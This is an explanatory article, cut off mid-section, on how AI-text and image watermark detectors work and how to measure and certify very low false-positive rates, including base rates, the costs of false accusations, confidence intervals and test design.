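# False-positive rates of watermark detectors: how to measure very low error rates and why it matters for deployment

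## What a watermark detector tests and what counts as a false positive

A watermark for AI-generated content is a hidden statistical pattern that a company builds into the text, images, audio or video its models produce. A watermark detector measures how strongly an item shows the pattern and flags the item when the pattern is strong enough. Detectors sometimes miss watermarked content, and they sometimes flag content that has no watermark, which is called a false positive. Because a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating or cast doubt on a genuine photograph, watermark designers quote very low false-positive rates, down to a few in 100,000. Checking such a rate requires knowing what the detector computes and which errors the rate covers.

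### How a green list marks a text

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that typically has 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a number called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Text watermarks change how that token is drawn.

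*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that is easiest to follow. Before the model draws each token, the software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a hash function, which returns a random-looking number that is always the same for the same input. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, holding the rest. The software then adds a fixed bonus δ to the logit of every green token, and the model draws as usual.

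The bonus has more effect when the model has many plausible next tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green, δ is 2, and many tokens are equally likely. The bonus then raises the chance of a green token from 50% to about 88%. But after "Barack", nearly all the probability is on "Obama", so the bonus changes very little. A token that is green after one token may be red after another, and a new key changes all the lists. Nobody can tell which tokens were favoured without the key.

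### From a count of green tokens to a p-value

The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It splits the passage into tokens, uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position, and counts how many tokens are on their green list. A writer without the key can only pick green tokens by chance, so if half the vocabulary is green at each position, about half of that writer's tokens should be green.

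Statisticians call this starting assumption the null hypothesis, and the detector rejects it only when the evidence against it is strong. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the text having a human author. Kirchenbauer and colleagues define it as the text having been produced without knowledge of the red-list rule. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more generally still, as statistical independence between the content and the key. The broader definitions fit practice better because they also cover AI-generated text that doesn't carry the watermark being tested for. For example, a rival company's model may use a different key or no watermark at all, so flagging an essay it generated is a false positive.

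To judge whether a count is surprisingly high, the green-list detector converts it into a score, the number on which it bases its decision. With T tokens in the passage and g of them green, the score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the surplus or deficit that luck alone produces. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green. The expected number of green tokens is 9, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The passage has 28, a surplus of 19, so z is about 7.3. The paper gives 7.4 and puts the probability of such a result by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion.

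An item's p-value is the probability that an unmarked item would score at least as high as it did. The detector flags every item whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, which is equivalent to flagging every item whose p-value is small enough. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4 and state that it produces false positives at a rate of 3 in 100,000. If the colours at different positions are independent and the passage is long, the green count in unmarked text closely follows a bell curve, and the area under that curve more than four standard deviations above the mean is 0.00003. Real text can break both conditions, for instance by repeating a phrase whose colours are then the same every time. So 3 in 100,000 is a nominal rate, meaning one calculated from a formula or stated by the detector's maker. The measured rate is the share of unmarked items that the detector flags when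 it is run on them.

Both are values of the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of unmarked items that the detector flags as watermarked. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked items that it flags. In a test on about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a TPR of 98.4% at the z = 4 threshold. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so an FPR means little unless it is reported with the TPR at the same threshold.

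A p-value describes only how unmarked text behaves, though it is easy to misread as the probability that a human wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes detection as estimating how likely it is that Claude, the company's model, partly wrote a passage. That likelihood can't be calculated from a p-value alone, because it also depends on how much of the text being tested is watermarked.

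Suppose a detector for passages of 256 tokens, roughly 190 English words, is advertised as falsely flagging one passage in 100,000. It counts green tokens, and half the vocabulary is green, so unmarked passages should average 128 green tokens with a standard deviation of 8. A threshold of z = 4 corresponds to 160 green tokens. Under a normal approximation, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 requires a z of about 4.26, so the detector may flag only passages with at least 163 green tokens. If something about the key or the texts made 51% of unmarked tokens green, the average would rise by fewer than three tokens, but the detector would flag about four times as many unmarked passages. A bias that small is easy to miss in the average score, so an auditor has to check how often unmarked passages get the rare high scores that trigger a flag.

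### Scores in other schemes

Most other watermarks also use a key, a score, and a calculation of the scores expected on unmarked content. They differ in how the key influences the output.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised the Gumbel-max scheme in 2022. The key and the preceding tokens determine a pseudorandom number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the token with the largest value of log(U)/P, where P is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over the pseudorandom numbers, this picks each token with probability P, as ordinary sampling would, but the chosen tokens tend to have a U close to 1. The detector adds up −log(1 − U) over the tokens of the passage. On unmarked text each term averages 1, so 256 tokens should score about 256, with a standard deviation of 16, and the tail probability comes from a Gamma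 distribution rather than a bell curve.

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, runs candidate tokens through a tournament that favours those with larger "g-values", pseudorandom numbers that depend on the key. One version of its detector takes the mean g-value of the passage and calculates a p-value from the normal distribution. Another computes a learned score that its designers call Bayesian. No formula gives the distribution of that score on unmarked text, so the operator has to set the threshold from a sample of such text.

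OpenAI's textGrain assigns key-dependent costs to tokens and uses them to shift the token probabilities within an "entropy budget", which limits how much the watermark may reduce the randomness of the model's choices. Xiang Li, the first author of its technical paper, gave a simplified example to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In it, a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of all keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average across keys stays at 50% even though each key favors one word. The detector sums scores derived from the costs and compares the total with a Gamma distribution.

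For images, the evidence is often a string of bits. Stable Signature alters the part of an image generator that produces the final picture, so that every picture carries the same signature. VideoSeal inserts a message with a separate trained network. For both, an extractor reads bits from the image, and the detector counts how many match the key. The detector assumes that each bit read from an unmarked image has an independent 50% chance of matching. Under that assumption, a detector with a 48-bit key must require at least 39 matches to flag no more than one in 100,000 unmarked images.

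### Who runs these detectors

European law explains most of the timing. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. Google was already using SynthID-Text in its Gemini models, and Information Age reports that it also marks most of its AI-generated images, audio and video. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now covers Claude models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, wherever the company offers them. OpenAI announced textGrain on October 5, 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes a rollout to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, with the mark optional for API customers worldwide. For images, OpenAI combines SynthID pixel watermarks with signed metadata (InfoQ, 2026).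 The French company Mistral published its own Gumbel-max watermark on December 2.

Few people can run the text detectors. Anthropic has opened its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies, EU civil society groups and selected business customers. OpenAI grants access to researchers and expert organisations case by case, although its tools for checking images and audio are public. Aaronson complains in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that Google restricted detection so heavily that colleagues who wanted to check student essays got little use from it. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. They suspect that Google's deployed detector uses the Bayesian score, but could not confirm it.

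Most available performance figures are for false-positive limits far looser than one in 100,000. OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones at a target FPR of 1%. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91% to 95% on 256-token outputs, the length in the running example, but at a target FPR of 0.1%, which allows a hundred times as many false flags as a limit of one in 100,000. These figures don't show how much watermarked text a detector would catch at that stricter limit.

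### Three errors under one name

People use "false positive" for at least three different events, and an auditor cannot infer the rate of one from the rate of another.

A detector may flag content that never carried the watermark. Some of these false flags happen by chance. Even a perfectly built detector with a false-positive limit of one in 100,000 will flag about ten out of a million unmarked passages. Other false flags come from a flaw in the test, such as a formula that does not fit real text. The advertised rate in the example covers only these two kinds of false flags.

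Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release drafted by a person could add an AI watermark to it. The risk depends on the use. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries the full watermark. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the author's, and Anthropic expects that the corrections may be too few to detect. If the detector does flag such a document, it has worked correctly, because the watermark is present. The mistake is to conclude that Claude wrote the text because Claude processed it, and Anthropic itself says that the watermark cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. A stricter threshold will not prevent this mistake, since a long translated document can score as high as one that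 Claude composed. In an audit, the flag counts towards the TPR. If a translated press release were mistakenly included in a set of unmarked texts, a correct flag would be counted as a false positive.

AI-text classifiers such as Pangram and GPTZero, which many teachers and editors have in mind when they speak of AI detection, do not use a key. They are trained on examples of human and AI writing and learn to recognize features of style, such as words or sentence patterns that a model uses often. Their false positives therefore depend on how people write. Dao and colleagues cite earlier work in which such classifiers flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than those by native writers, and note that OpenAI withdrew a classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy. A watermark detector can also go wrong on particular kinds of text, but its score measures the match between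 the tokens and a secret key, and a plain or formulaic style is not in itself evidence of a watermark. The accuracy of style classifiers, whether good or bad, is therefore not evidence for or against the advertised false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

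## Deciding how low the false-positive rate must be

The operator of a watermark detector can set almost any nominal false-positive rate, such as one in 100,000, by moving the threshold. The right rate depends on how many items people will check, how many of those carry the watermark, and what happens to someone whose work the detector wrongly flags.

### Counting false flags

Google's SynthID checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome handle more than a million requests a day, as Constantin reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026). If 90% of a million daily requests concern content without a watermark, the detector checks 900,000 unmarked items a day. An FPR of 1% then gives 9,000 false flags a day, one in 100,000 gives 9, and one in a million gives about 1. The 90% is a guess, but even if only half of the items were unmarked, each count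 would fall by less than half. Text detectors probably handle far fewer requests for now, since few people have access to them.

An institution can set a target FPR by dividing the number of false flags it will accept by the number of unmarked passages it expects to check. Suppose a university has 20,000 students who each hand in ten short assignments a year, and each assignment counts as a single passage. If nobody uses the watermarked model, the detector checks 200,000 unmarked passages a year. At an FPR of 1%, it would falsely flag about 2,000 of them. To average no more than two false flags a year, the university needs an FPR of at most one in 100,000.

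When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it was holding back a text watermark it had already built, it described the method's false-positive rate as low but was worried about applying the method to large volumes of text (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, note that outsiders still can't tell how serious this problem is, because no company with a deployed text watermark has published how it calibrated its detector.

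### How often a flag is right

How far a teacher can trust a particular flag depends on how common the watermark is among the essays, as well as on the number of false flags.

If 1% of 10,000 essays carry the watermark, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% flags 90 of the 100 marked essays and 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones. Only about 48% of the 189 flagged essays are marked, so most of the flags are wrong. With the same TPR and an FPR of one in 10,000, the detector would flag about one unmarked essay, and about 99% of its flags would be right.

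This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If π is the share of items that carry the watermark, the chance that a flagged item is really marked is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

With a TPR of 90%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of items marked | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 1 in 10,000 | FPR 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
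| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% |

If watermarked items become ten times rarer, the FPR must fall about tenfold to keep flags equally trustworthy. A low share of watermarked items is realistic because a text detector typically checks for only one provider's watermark. If a fifth of all essays contain AI text, and one in twenty of those came from that provider, only 1% of essays are watermarked. The TPR affects the trustworthiness of a flag much less. With 1% of items watermarked and an FPR of one in 100,000, halving the TPR from 90% to 45% only lowers the chance that a flag is correct from 99.9% to 99.8%.

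### Who pays for a mistake

How trustworthy a flag must be depends on what people do with it. One way to put a number on this is to decide how many correct flags are worth one false one. If a false flag does as much harm as R correct flags do good, the detector does more good than harm only when

FPR < TPR × π / ((1 − π) × R).

If 1% of items are marked and the TPR is 90%, an R of 10 requires an FPR below about 1 in 1,100, and an R of 500 requires an FPR below about 1 in 55,000.

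An automatic "AI-generated" label in a social media feed has a fairly low R. A person whose post is wrongly labeled loses some credibility and perhaps some readers, and the platform can remove the label after a complaint. But nobody reviews the post before the label appears, and a platform that checks 100 million unmarked posts a day would mislabel 1,000 of them even at an FPR of one in 100,000. In this case, the number of false flags determines how low the FPR must be.

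Fact-checkers look at far fewer items. A team that tests 50 unmarked images a day would see a false flag every two days at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about one every five and a half years at a rate of one in 100,000. But each error is public, and it harms both the team's reputation and the person whose genuine picture the team calls fake. That person may be a politician. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool flagged five images posted by politicians who denied that AI had made or edited them.

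In a case of alleged cheating, nearly all the harm from a mistake falls on the student. The university that chose the detector suffers little unless the student appeals or sues, so it has less reason to insist on a low rate. An R of 500 doesn't seem excessive for a charge that can end a degree. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, cite false accusations against students when they criticise earlier research for concentrating on the TPR. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* similarly notes that even a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough for education or spam detection. Nemecek and colleagues also list OpenAI's concern that detection burdens non-native speakers more, since they rely more on AI for help with writing. A stricter threshold wouldn't remove that unfairness, because those flags may be correct.

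Someone can lose a lawsuit or, in a criminal trial, their liberty because of a false flag offered as evidence. The other side can challenge the flag, and should ask how the document came to be tested. If an investigator ran 500,000 unmarked documents through a detector with an FPR of one in 100,000, it would flag about five, and showing the court one of them would prove very little. A commenter on *Is text watermarking a lost cause?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that a court case, a threatening letter and an internal rule each need a different standard of proof. The commenter argued that a designer who wants false flags to be "almost impossible" has to define the phrase before anyone can say whether the design succeeds.

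### What a stricter limit costs

A lower FPR requires a higher threshold, so the detector misses more watermarked content. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green, as in the running example, and that the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 65%. A watermarked passage of 256 tokens then averages about 166 green tokens. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is 148 green tokens, and nearly every watermarked passage reaches it. For an FPR of one in 100,000, the threshold is 163, and about 70% of watermarked passages reach it. For one in a million, the threshold is 167, and only about half reach it.

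The loss depends heavily on length. Under the same assumptions, and treating each token's colour as independent, the TPR is:

| Tokens in the passage | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51% | 2% |
| 128 | 85% | 16% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

Short passages lose most because chance affects them more. The watermark's surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the passage, while the typical chance surplus grows only with the square root of the length. At 64 tokens, the average watermarked passage is 2.4 standard deviations above the level expected of unmarked text, well short of the 4.26 that the stricter limit requires. At 512 tokens, it is 6.8 above. Very short passages cannot be detected at these limits, however strong the watermark is. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a passage needs at least 16 tokens to reach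 their threshold of z = 4 when half the vocabulary is green. An FPR of one in 100,000 requires at least 17, because 16 unmarked tokens have a one in 65,536 chance of all being green.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, give a formula for the length at which the average watermarked passage reaches the threshold:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ).

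Here ε is the relative increase in green tokens, which is 0.3 if their share rises from 50% to 65%. The formula gives about 60 tokens for an FPR of 1%, 200 for one in 100,000 and 250 for one in a million, so the last tenfold reduction adds only a quarter to the required length. Editing that halves ε has a larger effect, because it quadruples the required length. In the paper's human study, volunteers rewrote watermarked text to try to remove the watermark. At an FPR of one in 100,000, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find it.

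Fernandez and colleagues measured TPRs at this limit for a chatbot, Guanaco-7b, which answered 1,000 ordinary instructions. With a green-list watermark based on the preceding token, the detector caught 41% of the answers when the bonus δ was 2, and 88% when it was 4. When the researchers replaced each token with a probability of 30%, those rates fell to 5% and 58%. The larger bonus also made the answers less similar in meaning to the model's unwatermarked answers, according to an automatic measure. An operator can therefore recover some of the lost detections with a stronger watermark, but this lowers the quality of the text. Dao and colleagues found that protecting against an unlucky key reduces the TPR somewhat further.

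A TPR is uninformative without the corresponding FPR, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100%. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, which is the probability that a random watermarked passage scores higher than a random unmarked one. However, a detector with a high AUC can still miss most watermarked passages at a low FPR. For the 128-token passages in the table, the AUC is about 0.99, but the detector catches only 16% of them at an FPR of one in 100,000.

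Like OpenAI, Dao and colleagues used an advertised FPR of 1% when they tested the deployed text watermarks. That rate is far too high for a large deployment. For images, Rijo (2026) writes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that DeepMind researchers reported a TPR of 99.72% at an FPR of 0.1% for SynthID-O, a variant of Google's watermark for partners, on altered images. This FPR is ten times lower, but it would still produce 900 false flags a day if the detector checked 900,000 unmarked items daily. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents that accompany Google's public detector, so its users don't know which FPR applies to them.

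### When a flag is one piece of evidence among several

Some people think such strictness is unnecessary because nobody should act on a flag alone. Rijo summarises the help page for Google's detector, which says that false flags happen in very rare cases and advises users to collect more than one data point before deciding. Bergmann (2026) argues in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, an article for IBM, that a text watermark is no "scarlet letter", partly because a detector gives a statistical probability and the public cannot see the mark.

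The arithmetic sometimes supports this view. Suppose a teacher tests only essays that their authors could not explain in conversation, and half of those essays are marked. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, about 99% of the flags will be right. Other evidence can come after the flag. If 1% of essays are marked, a flag from the same detector raises the chance that an essay is marked to 48%. If the teacher then finds that the whole essay appeared in the document at once, with no drafts, and this is ten times as common among marked essays as among unmarked ones, the chance rises to about 90%.

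But the other evidence has to be independent of the flag. Running the same detector on the same text again adds nothing, and a teacher who rereads a flagged essay and now finds the prose robotic has probably added very little. Reviewers also need enough time. If there were 9,000 false flags a day and each took ten minutes, reviewing them would occupy almost 190 people full time, and the correct flags would need review too. The review must also come before the harm, which rules out labels that appear automatically.

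It also helps if the reviewer can see how strong the evidence is, since a p-value of one in a million should count for far more than one just below 1%. For this reason, Brookings favours tools that report a probability, but OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a watermark, according to Rijo. A 1% rate can therefore be acceptable for a private first screening followed by careful human review, but it is too high for a public label or for an accusation that rests mainly on the flag.

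The detector in the running example might well be used for accusations, so the audit's target is the advertised rate of one in 100,000. At that rate, the university with 200,000 unmarked passages a year would see about two false flags. If 1% of passages were marked and the TPR were 70%, there would be about 700 correct flags for every false one. For a service that runs a million checks a day, one in a million might be better, but at this passage length the stricter limit would cut the TPR from about 70% to about 50%. The target applies to the actual false-positive rate, so a nominal rate of one in 100,000 is not enough to meet it.

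## How many unmarked items it takes to confirm a low rate

To check the advertised rate of one in 100,000, an auditor runs the detector on unmarked passages and counts the flags. A small test can't confirm a rate this low. On 10,000 passages, a detector with the advertised rate would flag nothing about 90% of the time, but a detector with ten times that rate would also flag nothing about 37% of the time. To confirm the rate, the auditor therefore needs to know how many passages to test and how many flags to allow.

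### From a count to an interval

Suppose the detector flags each unmarked passage with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of false positives X among n passages then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages out of n. When p is tiny, these probabilities depend almost entirely on np, the expected number of false positives. Testing a limit of one in 100,000 on 300,000 passages is therefore much like testing a limit of one in 1,000 on 3,000 passages. Passages from the same document are not fully independent, so an auditor who uses several from each needs more of them.

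The measured rate is k/n, and a confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The standard choice for rare events is the exact interval that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. The upper end of a 95% interval is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which a count of k or more would have that same probability. Over repeated tests, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

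If a detector flags 10 of a million unmarked passages, its measured rate is one in 100,000, or 10 per million. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per million, so the true rate could be about half the advertised rate or almost twice it, and this result doesn't confirm the claim. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, k, n−k+1) gives the lower end and BETA.INV(0.975, k+1, n−k) gives the upper end, where k is the number of flagged passages and n is the total.

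The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 3.8 to 16.2 per million here, which is too low at both ends. It fails when there are no false positives, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval contains only zero.

Measuring a rate precisely takes far more data than checking that it stays below a limit. Cérou, Furon and Guyader (2008), in *Experimental Assessment of the Reliability for Watermarking and Fingerprinting Schemes*, note that the relative standard deviation of a measured rate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of items tested and p is the true rate. Reducing it to 10% takes enough items to produce about 100 expected false positives, or 10 million items if the rate is one in 100,000. In their example, the DVD industry wanted recorders that would refuse to copy watermarked films. Its working group allowed one false alarm in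 400 hours of video, so that people could still record their own holiday films. With one decision every ten seconds, this limit is about one false alarm in 144,000 decisions. Cérou and colleagues calculated that an accurate test would need 40,000 hours of unmarked video, more than four years in real time, and none of the proposed watermarks could guarantee the required rate.

### When the detector flags nothing

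If the detector flags none of the n passages, the lower end of the interval is zero and only the upper end matters. An auditor who wants to know whether the rate is at most some limit can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The upper bound is then the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The bound is therefore about 3.0/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for the upper side, which raises the bound to about 3.7/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula over the rule of three because it works for any confidence level. For a one-sided 99% bound, the general formula gives about 4.6/n.

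These are the smallest numbers of independent unmarked items that can confirm a rate, provided that the detector flags none of them:

| FPR to confirm | 95%, one-sided | 95%, two-sided | 99%, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 36,887 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 368,887 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 3,688,878 | 4,605,168 |

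The running example needs about 300,000 passages, or 77 million tokens. Testing them takes little computing time, since a green-list detector only hashes and counts. Finding that many independent passages that are certain to be unmarked is harder.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule when a trial finds no case of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also describes how companies, under regulatory guidance, use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after approval, which can make an effect that no trial patient had look more common than it is. Similarly, if a detector flags none of 1,000 unmarked texts, 0.3% is the upper limit on its false-positive rate at 95% confidence, and quoting that limit as the actual rate would be as wrong as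 quoting zero.

### A test that a good detector can pass

Requiring zero false positives takes the fewest passages, but many detectors that are comfortably below the limit will fail the test. If a detector's true rate is one in 200,000, half the limit, the expected number of false positives in 300,000 passages is 1.5, and the chance of seeing none is only about 22%. Even a detector with a true rate of one in a million, a tenth of the limit, fails about a quarter of the time.

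A detector can also fail when its measured rate is well below the limit, which can look unfair. A detector that flags one passage in 300,000 has a measured rate of 3.3 per million, a third of the limit, but it fails because its one-sided upper bound is 15.8 per million. The test was too small to show that the detector meets the limit, so the failure does not show that the detector exceeds it.

A larger test can allow some false positives and still keep the risk of passing a detector that exceeds the limit at 5% or less. To find the size for a given allowance c, the auditor looks for the n at which a detector exactly at the limit would produce c or fewer false positives only 5% of the time. For a limit of one in 100,000, this gives:

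| False positives allowed | Passages needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 4 | 916,000 | 52% | over 99% |
| 12 | 1,945,000 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The number of passages needed depends on how far below the limit the detector's false-positive rate is likely to be. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, 475,000 passages are enough for a fair test, but if it is half the limit, the test needs almost two million.

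A detector whose true FPR equals the limit will nearly always fail, however large the test. In the running example, if the colours in unmarked text are independent and half of them are green, the exact binomial FPR at a threshold of 163 green tokens is 7.2 per million. That is within the limit, but the detector would pass the largest plan in the table only about 36% of the time. At a threshold of 164, the FPR falls to 4.0 per million and the chance of passing rises to about 95%. Under the earlier assumptions about the strength of the watermark, the stricter threshold lowers the TPR from about 70% to 65%. A maker who wants a rate certified should therefore design for a lower one.

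Reliability engineers use a "three times rule" that is easy to confuse with the rule of three. STAT COE (2013), a report from a test-planning centre at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes it as a test that lasts three times the required average time between failures and allows one failure. Passing demonstrates the requirement with only 80% confidence. Under this rule, a watermark detector could produce one false positive in 300,000 unmarked items and still pass. A detector exactly at the limit would have a 20% chance of passing, compared with 5% under the rule of three.

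The auditor also has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose an auditor tests 300,000 passages, finds one false positive, and then adds 175,000 more to try to pass the second plan in the table. A detector exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions raise it more. The auditor can test in stages, but must fix them in advance and make each one strict enough to keep the total risk at 5%.

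For the running example, a sensible plan is to test 1,945,000 independent passages and accept the advertised rate if the detector flags no more than 12. If the auditor can find only 300,000 passages, the zero-failure plan is still valid, but the auditor could conclude little about the detector from a failed test.

### A check on 6,791 texts

Published checks of low false-positive rates usually use far fewer unmarked items. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) proposes a watermark that carries a message of 16 to 32 bits. The software turns the message into a straight line in a finite number system and writes points on that line into the text. The detector reads points back from a text and flags it if enough of them lie on one line. The designers set this threshold using a formula that gives an upper bound on the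 probability that random points will line up.

To test the formula, Janas and colleagues ran the detector on 6,791 human-written answers, each at least 208 tokens long. At the thresholds meant to keep the FPR below one in 10,000, the detector flagged two texts with the 16-bit version, one each with the 20-bit and 24-bit versions, and none with the 32-bit version. One text in 6,791 is about 1.5 in 10,000, so even a single false positive put the measured rate above the target. They conclude that the thresholds miss the target for the three smaller message sizes and meet it for the largest.

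The counts are too small for either conclusion. A detector exactly on target would flag at least one of 6,791 texts about 49% of the time, and at least two about 15% of the time. The 32-bit version flagged none, which is compatible with any true rate up to about 4.4 in 10,000, more than four times the target. Janas and colleagues treat the zero as consistent with any rate below 1.5 in 10,000, but that is the smallest non-zero rate the test could record, not an upper limit on the true rate. They acknowledge that results based on a single text are very uncertain, and they call the experiment "underpowered" for checking predicted rates between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million.

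One of those single flags is still informative, because one false positive can be enough to refute a very low rate even when the test is too small to confirm it. For the 24-bit version with a threshold of five points, the formula predicts an FPR of at most 9 in 100 million. If that were correct, the chance of even one false positive in 6,791 texts would be about one in 1,600, or about one in 200 after allowing for the experiment's eight comparisons. The formula therefore very probably fails for real text at this threshold. The designers' explanation is plausible, since the formula assumes independent, evenly distributed points, while some words in real text are far more common than others.

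### Why the final test needs fresh data

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes a system in which a provider writes rules about which requests need a strong watermark, a weak one or none. An AI agent then searches for green-list settings that satisfy each rule. The researchers set the detectors' thresholds on 5,000 unmarked texts and measured the false-positive rate on another 5,000.

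At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the detectors each flagged between four and nine of the second 5,000 texts, or 0.08% to 0.18%. Every 95% interval contained the nominal rate, so the test found no clear violation. It doesn't confirm the rate, however, because the upper ends of the intervals ran from about 0.21% to 0.34%. A detector could flag at most one of 5,000 texts to confirm a limit of 0.1% with one-sided 95% confidence.

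The second set of texts had also already been used in the search. The agent received the FPR measured on those texts along with its other results and used these results to choose its next settings, so settings that happened to do well on these particular texts were more likely to be kept. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the intervals as descriptive only and state that an independent assessment would need new unmarked text.

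Choosing a detector configuration by its test results can make its false-positive rate look lower than it is. Suppose a maker tests ten configurations, each with a true false-positive rate of exactly one in 100,000, on the same 300,000 unmarked passages. Each configuration has a 5% chance of producing no false positives. If the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will produce none. The maker can then present that one as having passed.

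Setting the threshold on the test data creates the same problem. If the maker moves the threshold until exactly three of 300,000 passages are flagged, the measured rate is one in 100,000 regardless of the detector. The true rate may be different, because the three highest scores in the sample may be unusually low or high, and counting the same passages again can't reveal the error. The chance that the true rate exceeds one in 100,000 is between 42% and 65%, depending on where the threshold falls between the third- and fourth-highest scores.

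The remedy is to split the unmarked content before anyone looks at the scores. For example, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) benchmarks provenance tools for images, audio and video. It sets the thresholds for content fingerprints on one half of the negatives and measures false matches on the other. All versions of a document belong on the same side of the split, because otherwise the test set could contain near-copies of content the maker has already seen.

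Before the final test, the maker should fix the key, the tokenizer, the detector's code and the threshold. If the detector fails and the maker changes any of them, the next test needs new passages. The auditor must also decide beforehand which passages to exclude. Removing odd flagged passages afterward, such as a table or a song lyric that repeats one line, lowers the measured rate without improving the detector. If a flagged passage turns out to contain watermarked text, the auditor may remove it, but only after searching the unflagged passages from the same source with equal care.

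### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Confirming a false-positive rate as low as one in 100,000 by counting flags takes at least about 300,000 independent unmarked passages at 95% confidence. The detector's scores contain more information than the flags, because passages that score just below the threshold also help estimate the tail of the score distribution.

The simplest way to use this information is to fit a bell curve to all the scores and calculate the area above the threshold. Cérou and colleagues criticise watermark designers for doing this too readily. The approximation is least accurate far out in the tail, which determines a low FPR. In the running example, if the standard deviation of the green count were 10% larger than the value in the formula, the detector would flag about five times as many unmarked passages.

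Extreme-value theory offers a method that ignores the middle of the distribution. The auditor picks a high cutoff u, well below the detector's threshold, and looks only at how far the scores above u exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. If k of n unmarked passages score above u, the estimated FPR at a threshold t is

FPR(t) ≈ (k/n) × (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

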